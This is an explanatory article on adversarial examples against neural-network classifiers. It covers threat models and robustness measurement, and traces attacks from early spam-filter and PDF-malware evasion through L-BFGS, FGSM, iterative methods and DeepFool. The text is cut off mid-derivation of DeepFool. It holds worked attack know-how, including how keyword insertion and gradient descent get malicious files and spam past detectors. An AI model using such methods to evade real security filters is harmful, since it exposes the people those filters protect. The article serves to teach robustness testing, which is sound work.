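# Adversarial examples in neural networks and the fast attacks used to find them before deployment

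## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the subject back to work on spam filters in 2004. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count spam, malware and advertisements that evade ad blockers among the practical cases. They are less sure about attacks on the road signs that self-driving cars read, a common example in papers, because few attackers would profit from them.

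Testers with no particular attacker in mind also use adversarial examples, to find out how badly a model can fail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures directly. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) illustrates the difference with artificial snow, one of the distortions it applies to images. Heavy snow in random places hardly affected classifiers, but lighter snow exposed more of their errors when an optimiser chose where to put it.

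### Scores, loss and gradient

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function f that takes such a list, x, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, usually converts the raw scores (the logits) into positive numbers that add up to one, which people can read as probabilities. The classifier computes the scores using its weights, often millions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed.

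Training uses a loss, L(f(x), y), to measure how wrong the network's output f(x) is when the correct class is y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

A gradient is a list of slopes. During training, the programmer holds the image fixed, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the input to find changes that raise the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such slopes, one for each number in the image. If the slope for the red value of some pixel is +2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02; if the slope is −2, lowering the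 value by 0.01 does the same. The estimate is accurate only for small changes to the image, so many attacks take a small step and compute the gradient again.

Computing the scores for one input takes a forward pass through the network. One backward pass then yields the whole gradient, all 3,072 slopes. Someone without access to the network's internals would have to change each input number slightly and rerun the network each time, which takes 3,072 extra forward passes even for a very small image.

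### How large is a small change?

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. If four grey pixels with brightness levels 120, 64, 200 and 33 are changed to 123, 64, 196 and 33, the perturbation is (+3, 0, −4, 0). The four common norms measure it as follows.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for the patch |
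|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. Under an ℓ0 budget of one, the attacker can change one entry of the image by any amount, even from black to white, but no others. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every entry, each by at most ε.

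Many papers use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The largest change in the patch above is 4 levels, half of this budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

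A robustness figure is not much use without its norm and ε, because those two CIFAR-10 budgets permit quite different images. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget on one value can move it by half the brightness range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

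Every budget relies on the assumption that changes within it don't alter the true class, so that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets fit real threats poorly. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a program as he likes, provided that it still does its damage. They defend the norms on the grounds that a model which fails under these narrow limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Success within the limits is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand realistic attacks, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge this by calling such robustness necessary but not sufficient.

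### The threat model and the two search problems

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The US standards institute NIST classifies attacks by the same criteria in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model partly because, without one, no experiment can refute the claim that a model is robust.

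Finding an adversarial example is then an optimisation problem, and it comes in two forms. The first fixes the budget and looks for the worst error within it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second fixes the error and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here argmax f is the class with the highest score, and in both problems x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack programs, sorts attacks into these two families, fixed-budget and minimum-norm.

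In the fixed-budget problem, the loss is a proxy for misclassification, and a correct prediction can have a higher loss than an error. With ten classes, a network can give the correct class a probability of 0.3 and still predict it, at a loss of 1.2, if no other class has a higher probability. It can also give the correct class 0.45 and a wrong one 0.5, which is an error at a loss of 0.8. Some attacks therefore replace cross-entropy with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

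A minimum-norm attack gives more information per run than a fixed-budget attack. Once it has found a distance for every test image, the success rate at any budget ε is the share of images whose distance is at most ε. The tester can use these rates to plot accuracy against perturbation size. A fixed-budget attack gives one point on that curve, so the tester has to repeat it at other budgets to get the rest.

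Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label, t, in advance. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe a simple method in which the attacker computes the gradient of t's score with respect to the image, takes a small step that raises the score, and repeats until t has the highest score. Targeted attacks are harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on a ten-class model can succeed with any of nine. For malware, the distinction nearly disappears because the attacker only wants the "harmless" label. Older security papers use "targeted" differently. Biggio and Roli call an attack targeted if it aims at particular inputs or users, and say that an attack seeking a particular wrong label causes a "specific" error.

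A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker either sees only the model's outputs, which may be all the probabilities or just the top label, or develops the attack on a different model. Biggio and Roli describe a gray-box attacker in between, who knows the type of model but not its weights or training data, and who trains a substitute to attack. Testers usually give the attacker full access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack under the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

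### Why the measured score is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. There are too many perturbations to check one by one. With a budget of 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so one image has as many as 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time) even for networks with a single layer. Testers instead run an attack and report the share of images on which the attack fails.

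Suppose a model classifies the first nine of ten test images correctly. A tester tries a one-step attack and then a stronger hundred-step attack, both within the same perturbation budget.

| Test | Images still correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1–9 | 90% (clean accuracy) |
| One-step attack | 1–6 | 60% |
| Hundred-step attack | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 40% |
| Both, worst result per image | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |

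The model is the same in every row. A successful attack is conclusive because it produces an altered image that the model mislabels, but a failed attack shows only that one search found no such image. The stronger attack failed on image 7 but the weaker one succeeded, so even the 40% figure was too high. Robust accuracy on these ten images is at most 30% and may be zero. A lower bound above zero requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists for a given image.

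An attack's success rate depends on whether it includes images the model misclassified before the attack. The one-step attack fooled the model on three of the nine images it had classified correctly, a rate of 33%. The formula used by Cinà and colleagues also counts the image that was already misclassified as a success and divides by all ten, which gives 40%.

Real measurements differ in the same way. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a 2019 CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 89.69%. Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, left it with a robust accuracy of 69.35%. Plain projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps of fixed size and stays within the budget, left it with 62.02%. Both attacks were limited to 500 steps per image. The RobustBench leaderboard lists 59.53%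 for the same network and budget. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes a larger gap, of over 22 percentage points, between a very long PGD run and a newer attack on a classifier of handwritten digits.

On another of Doldo and colleagues' networks the order was reversed, by half a point, so their figures are not enough to conclude that plain PGD is the better algorithm. Results also depend on how an attack is implemented. Cinà and colleagues score each attack out of 100 by how close it comes to the smallest perturbations that any attack in their comparison found. Auto-PGD under the ℓ1 norm scored 90.9 in its original code and about 26 in another library's version, which ran five random starts instead of one and used up its allowance of passes. None of the 102 implementations they tried reached 100.

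### What an attack costs

The natural way to measure the work a white-box attack does is to count passes through the network. One step of a gradient attack normally takes one forward and one backward pass, so a thousand steps on one image take a thousand of each. For black-box attacks, the measure is the number of queries, which are inputs sent to a model whose internals the attacker cannot see. Cinà and colleagues call every pass a query, so their "query budget" of 2,000 amounts to a thousand ordinary steps. Either kind of attack can also be timed in seconds, but the result depends on the hardware and the code. A fast attack finds adversarial examples with few passes, few queries or in little time.

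The number of passes an attack makes through the network does not always predict its running time. In Cinà and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, PGD made 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes in 282 seconds. Auto-PGD made about a quarter fewer passes but took 712 seconds. Under the ℓ2 norm, DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, took 21 seconds in one library and 318 in another, largely because the second version made five times as many backward passes. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, finished in 8 seconds with 40 forward and 20 backward passes, including repeats of the step at different perturbation sizes to find the smallest that worked. It scored 62.9 out of 100 for closeness to the best perturbations, compared with 97.5 for Auto-PGD.

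Running thorough attacks on many images takes a lot of computation. Doldo and colleagues estimate that one evaluation on the ImageNet test set, at the recommended thousand steps per image, takes as many passes as training a network on ImageNet for 100 rounds. On one large ImageNet model, their PGD run took 29.1 million steps. The median image that it fooled needed only three steps, and more than 99% of the total went to images that it failed to fool in a thousand. A more robust model therefore takes more computation to test. Croce and colleagues' standard set of attacks took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours per model on a single graphics processor of a type that is now several generations old.

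A tester with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it among models, images and attack steps. Ten million steps are enough for a thousand steps on each of 10,000 images for one model, or for ten steps on each of those images for a hundred models. Testing fewer images increases the sampling error, but by a known amount. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the error is about 5 percentage points on 100 images and 1.6 on 1,000. Weakening the attack raises the measured robust accuracy by an unknown amount, and testing more images doesn't correct this. Croce and colleagues save compute by using 5,000 images for ImageNet and by running their four attacks in sequence, each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

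## 2004–2014: The first evasion attacks and the fast gradient sign method

The earliest attacks on classifiers took hardly any computation because an attacker could see from the model what to change. Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, which gives each word a score equal to the logarithm of how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold, and the word "syntax" subtracts 1.5 points because it rarely appears in spam. Adding five such words to the end of the message gets it through the filter.

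In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out which changes would get spam past a filter with the least effort, and tested them on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered messages. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when he could only swap words for synonyms. They then built a filter that allows for the chance that a message is disguised spam, which missed 93 of the messages with added words. But its designer has to know the spammer's methods and how much effort each change takes him. Over repeated rounds, the spammer and the filter kept changing in response to each other. Words the spammer had used became signs of spam, so he dropped them, and the filter then began to treat them as innocent again.

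Naive Bayes is a linear classifier, which means its score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Biggio and Roli recall that researchers knew well before 2010 that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and that many expected nonlinear ones to be harder. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this when they tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and only 0.025% of the files evaded it under their most aggressive attack. But that attack was suited to linear classifiers, and nobody had yet tried one designed for a nonlinear detector.

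### Descending the classifier's score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, designed one by following the gradient. Their classifier computes a score g(x) from a list of features x, and labels the sample malicious unless the score is below zero. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and solves

minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

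where d is a distance and d_max is the budget. At each step the attack computes the gradient of the score and moves a fixed distance in the direction that lowers it. If the sample is now outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the edge. It stops when the score has almost stopped changing. It doesn't stop on first crossing the boundary between the classes, because a defender could catch a sample that had only just crossed by shifting the threshold a little.

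Such a descent can drift into a region that contains no training data of either kind. The score means little there, and it may level off before it reaches zero. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here the xᵢ are n legitimate samples the attacker has collected. The function k is largest when x is close to xᵢ and decreases with distance at a rate set by h, so the sum is large where legitimate samples are dense. The weight λ sets how strongly the attack favours these regions. They called this term mimicry.

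They first tried the attack on a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. An SVM is a classifier that puts the widest possible gap between two classes. Each image had 784 pixels, and the attack could change their brightness by a total of 5,000 levels. Without mimicry, the classifier soon labeled the altered 3 as a 7, but the final image only weakly resembled a 7. With mimicry, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a blend of the two digits.

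The PDF test was closer to a real attack. The detector counted about 100 structural keywords in each file. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't easily remove them without breaking the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most influential keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next most influential one. SVMs with curved boundaries were somewhat harder to evade.

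Neural networks seemed much more robust because the attack stalled after a few steps on most malicious files. Far from the boundary, the networks' score was so flat that the gradient was close to zero. The mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow, and it then evaded the networks far more often. The first result had therefore measured a failure of the search, and for years researchers would continue to mistake such failures for robustness when testing defences that hide the gradient.

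The attacker didn't need the detector's internals either. Biggio and colleagues labelled 100 files by querying the real detector, trained a substitute on them, and attacked the substitute. Without mimicry, the resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it.

### The smallest change to an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. They hadn't set out to evade anything. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what a network had learned about each class, and expected that changing an image's label would take visible changes to the object or the background. They looked for the smallest perturbation r that gives the image x a chosen wrong label l:

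minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

This is a targeted, minimum-norm attack. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + L(f(x + r), l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The second term is small when the network gives l a high probability, and a larger weight c penalizes large perturbations more heavily.

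1. Choose a value of c and start from the original image.
2. Minimise the sum with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the function curves and so takes better-aimed steps than plain gradient descent. The box-constrained version keeps every pixel within its range. Each step needs at least one forward and one backward pass.
3. Check whether the network now gives the image the label l.
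4. Change c and repeat, keeping the smallest perturbation that worked.

The paper describes the last step as a line search for the minimum c for which the attack succeeds. But in the formula as printed, a small c penalises large perturbations only lightly, so the closest image comes from the largest c that still works. Either way, the attacker has to run a separate optimisation for every value of c. Ten values with fifty steps each would take 500 forward and 500 backward passes for one image.

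The search succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, so this is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 made small networks with two hidden layers misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right.

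They then tested each network on the images they had altered to fool the others. The table gives the error rates for four of their six models. The softmax classifier has no hidden layers and is therefore linear. The autoencoder model classifies digits from features it learned without labels.

| Images altered to fool | Softmax | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
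| Softmax | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| 100-unit network | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| 200-unit network | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| Random noise | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

These figures are the first evidence of transferability in deep networks, and they are uneven. Images made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network a fifth of the time, but only 6.6% of those made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit one. Some of the high rates elsewhere in the experiment are weak evidence of transfer. A heavily regularised linear model (one trained with a strong penalty on large weights) misclassified 21% to 25% of the images made for the three models with hidden layers, but it also misclassified 21% of unaltered digits. The comparison with noise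 is more convincing, since noise of 0.1 was larger than any perturbation in the table and caused almost no errors in the deeper models.

Networks trained on the same images might learn the same quirks from them. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained two networks on the first half and one on the second. Test images perturbed to fool one first-half network raised the other's error to 26.2%, but raised the second-half network's error only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%. A minimum-norm attack stops just past one network's boundary, so it easily falls short of another's. The results with enlarged perturbations suggest that the direction of a perturbation transfers between networks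 much better than the exact distance to the boundary.

### Pockets in the space of images

To explain how a network could classify new images well when there was an error right beside each of them, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable but present almost everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a classifier that should separate positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so random tests would almost certainly find no errors, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. They objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

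Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change to its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000, excluding the layers that rescale contrast. The researchers warned that a large bound doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist. According to slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the presenter found the bounds unpersuasive as an explanation of adversarial examples. An audience member, David Choi, wondered whether the effect was generic in spaces with very many dimensions. A month later, three researchers at Google published a similar argument.

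### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, where earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Their argument begins with a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A perturbation δ changes the score to

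w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The inputs contribute to w·δ separately, so he can treat them one at a time. He raises an input by ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative, and either way he gains ε times the size of the weight. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(w)

and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). If the average size of a weight is m, this comes to εmn. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the change in the score grows with their number.

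A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the attacker can shift the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the weights are similar in size, each input contributes only a tiny amount. Random noise that moves each input up or down by the same 8/255 mostly cancels out. If every weight has size 0.01, the noise shifts the score by about 0.017 (one standard deviation), because random contributions add up with the square root of their number. The attack's shift is about 55 times as large. If the boundary between two classes is at a score of zero, an image with a score of 0.5 would keep its class under the noise, but the attack could lower its score to −0.46 and change its class.

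A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its gradient gives a linear approximation of the loss:

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + δ·∇ₓL

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the inputs. Its slopes take the place of the weights in the argument above, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

If the slopes for four inputs are +2, −0.1, 0 and +0.5, and ε is 8 brightness levels, FGSM changes the inputs by +8, −8, 0 and +8 levels. A slope of −0.1 gets as large a change as a slope of +2 because an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker move every input the full distance. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker would do better to change each input in proportion to its slope. For a linear classifier with two classes, no ℓ∞ attack of the same size can do better than FGSM. For a deep network, FGSM relies on the linear approximation holding over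 the whole step.

Goodfellow and colleagues had reasons to hope that it would. Designers prefer nearly linear components because they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so both are made of linear pieces. The table gives several models' error rates on images altered by FGSM and the average confidence of their wrong answers.

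| Model | Data | ε | Error | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random ±ε noise | MNIST | 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise up to ε | MNIST | 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
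| Maxout, trained on FGSM images | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The budgets are large by later standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which the researchers defended by arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to images after preprocessing, so it isn't directly comparable with 8/255. The networks were also small and the data easy, and the error rates are now only of historical interest.

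The two noise rows are a control. A network trained on random noise within the budget did about as badly as one trained without it, which fits the arithmetic above. Noise hardly changes the score, so training on it gives the network almost nothing to correct.

Training on FGSM images worked much better. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version, and they made new FGSM images throughout training to match the changing weights. The error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. With a larger network and all 60,000 training images, the average error on unaltered digits was 0.78%, compared with 0.94% for a smaller network trained without FGSM images. The 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so a stronger attack could find further errors. Later work on adversarial training had to address this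 problem.

### Is linearity the cause?

If the linear account is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, since any perturbation that points far enough in the gradient's direction will work. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for a single digit and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers, which is evidence against scattered pockets. The linear account also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models: if different networks all learn something close to the same linear classifier, one direction will fool them all. The researchers attacked a maxout network and gave the images to two simpler models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is far from linear because its scores fall off with distance from stored centres. When both the maxout network and the softmax classifier were wrong, they chose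 the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The linear account predicts lower agreement for the RBF network, but 54.3% is still well above the one in nine expected from random guessing among the wrong digits. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis didn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

They also tested whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which would average out in an ensemble. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when FGSM attacked the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it attacked only one member. This is evidence against the individual-quirks explanation, but it would fit any theory in which networks share their weaknesses.

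Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this linearity in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network of ReLU units is made up of linear pieces. Their program finds every point where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version passes from one piece to another. The line crossed many pieces, whereas it would have stayed within one if the linear account held exactly. In a normally trained network, it typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces as a line of the same length in a random direction.

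Sotoudeh and Thakur noted that crossing many tiles wouldn't matter if they all had nearly the same slope. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250%, so the starting gradient described the network poorly over the length of an attack. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer tiles than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable.

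FGSM can still succeed when the slope varies a great deal along the line, because the attack raises the loss whenever the average slope over the whole line is positive. For example, a gradient that tripled in length without changing direction would produce a large error but help the attacker. Sotoudeh and Thakur's average doesn't separate changes in length from changes in direction, so it refutes the claim that networks are nearly linear around an image but doesn't show that the gradient at the original image points the wrong way.

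Tanay and Griffin had already disputed the argument about dimension. They pointed out that the effect of the perturbation grows with the number of inputs, but so does the original score w·x, so the ratio between them need not change. They trained linear SVMs to separate 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, which is about fifty times as many inputs. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The experiment shows that a large number of inputs isn't enough to make a classifier fragile. It doesn't rule out an effect from inputs that add new information, because enlarging images by interpolation adds pixels that mostly repeat what the old ones contained.

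Linearity alone is also not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100 by 100 images, in which the left half was random noise and the right half was entirely black or entirely white. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey towards white, which would change a person's answer too. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

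Their own account starts from the observation that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, two classes might be centred at +1 and −1 on a horizontal axis, with a vertical spread of only 0.001. A classifier that uses only the horizontal position has its boundary a distance of 1 from each centre. If the classifier also gives the vertical position a weight of 100, its score becomes horizontal + 100 × vertical. The extra term is only about 0.1 for real data, so the classifier still gets practically everything right. But a vertical move of just over 0.01 is now enough to take a point from the centre of one class across the boundary. The boundary has tilted until it lies almost alongside the data, and tests on ordinary data would not reveal the tilt.

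Tanay and Griffin proved that a linear classifier can always be tilted in this way if the data has directions of low variance, and they showed that training can produce the tilt when regularisation is weak. Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers behave as this account predicts. As regularisation increased, the distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14, although their test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%. The account has not been proved for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends it with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep the loss gradient within the directions in which real images vary.

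Only the arithmetic of the linear argument still holds. Thousands of small changes add up if they all push the score the same way, while random changes mostly cancel. This doesn't explain why training produces networks that depend so heavily on changes people can't see, and researchers were still proposing answers a decade later.

### What a single step gains and misses

FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass to check the new label. Its speed advantage over L-BFGS matters most in training, which needs a new perturbation each time an image is used. Training on the 60,000 MNIST digits for a hundred rounds requires six million adversarial examples. At 500 steps each, L-BFGS would need three billion forward and backward passes, compared with six million for FGSM. Szegedy and colleagues had also trained a small network on adversarial examples, but the computation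 L-BFGS required made further experiments difficult.

FGSM trades precision for speed. It changes almost every pixel by the full budget ε, even when a smaller change would fool the network. At ε = 0.25, the perturbation of an MNIST digit can have an ℓ2 length of 7, while the L-BFGS perturbations that fooled the two small networks averaged less than 2.

FGSM can also miss an adversarial example that lies within the budget. Suppose that after a move of t brightness levels in the FGSM direction the loss is 1 + 0.4t − 0.05t², and that the network makes a mistake when the loss exceeds 1.5. The slope at the start is 0.4, so the linear approximation gives a loss of 4.2 after 8 levels. The actual loss peaks at 1.8 after 4 levels and is back to 1 after 8. The attack succeeds with a budget of 4 but fails with a budget of 8, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.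 Trying several step sizes would solve the problem here, but it wouldn't help if the best direction changed along the way. FGSM also fails when the loss is so flat that the computer rounds the slopes to zero, because their signs are then zero too and the image doesn't change.

An attacker with enough compute for more passes can take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one to correct the direction. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack already did this, and it moved the input back to the edge of the budget when a step went past it. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers who later attacked deep networks with projected gradients reinvented the method independently.

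## 2015–2017: Attacks that take many gradient steps

The simplest remedy for FGSM's weakness is to run it many times with a small step and compute a new gradient before each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, named this the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

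where α is the step size. If a value in the image has moved more than ε from the original, the clip function moves it back to the edge of the budget. It also keeps every value within the valid brightness range.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels and 20 for a budget of 16. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. In the earlier example where FGSM jumped over the peak of the loss, the basic iterative method moves one brightness level at a time and stops at the peak, where the network misclassifies the image.

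They compared FGSM with the iterative method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 levels, but larger budgets made little difference until they passed 32 levels. At the largest budgets, people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels, but stopped improving after that. A targeted variant, which raises the probability of the class that the network rates least likely, made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often just make the network confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog, but the targeted variant caused larger errors, such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

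The method has some weaknesses. It always starts from the same place, so running it again gives the same result. With only ten steps, a pixel that takes two of them backwards ends up at 6 levels, short of the 8-level budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that multi-step examples transfer to other models somewhat less well than one-step examples, and they recommended one-step attacks against models whose gradients the attacker can't compute.

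### DeepFool

The basic iterative method needs a budget in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already published a minimum-norm attack that works out its own step length. Take a linear classifier with two classes, whose score is f(x) = w·x + b and whose boundary lies where the score is zero. The shortest way to the boundary runs straight along w:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

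If w is (3, 4) and the score is 5, the boundary is 5/5 = 1 unit away and r is (−0.6, −0.8).

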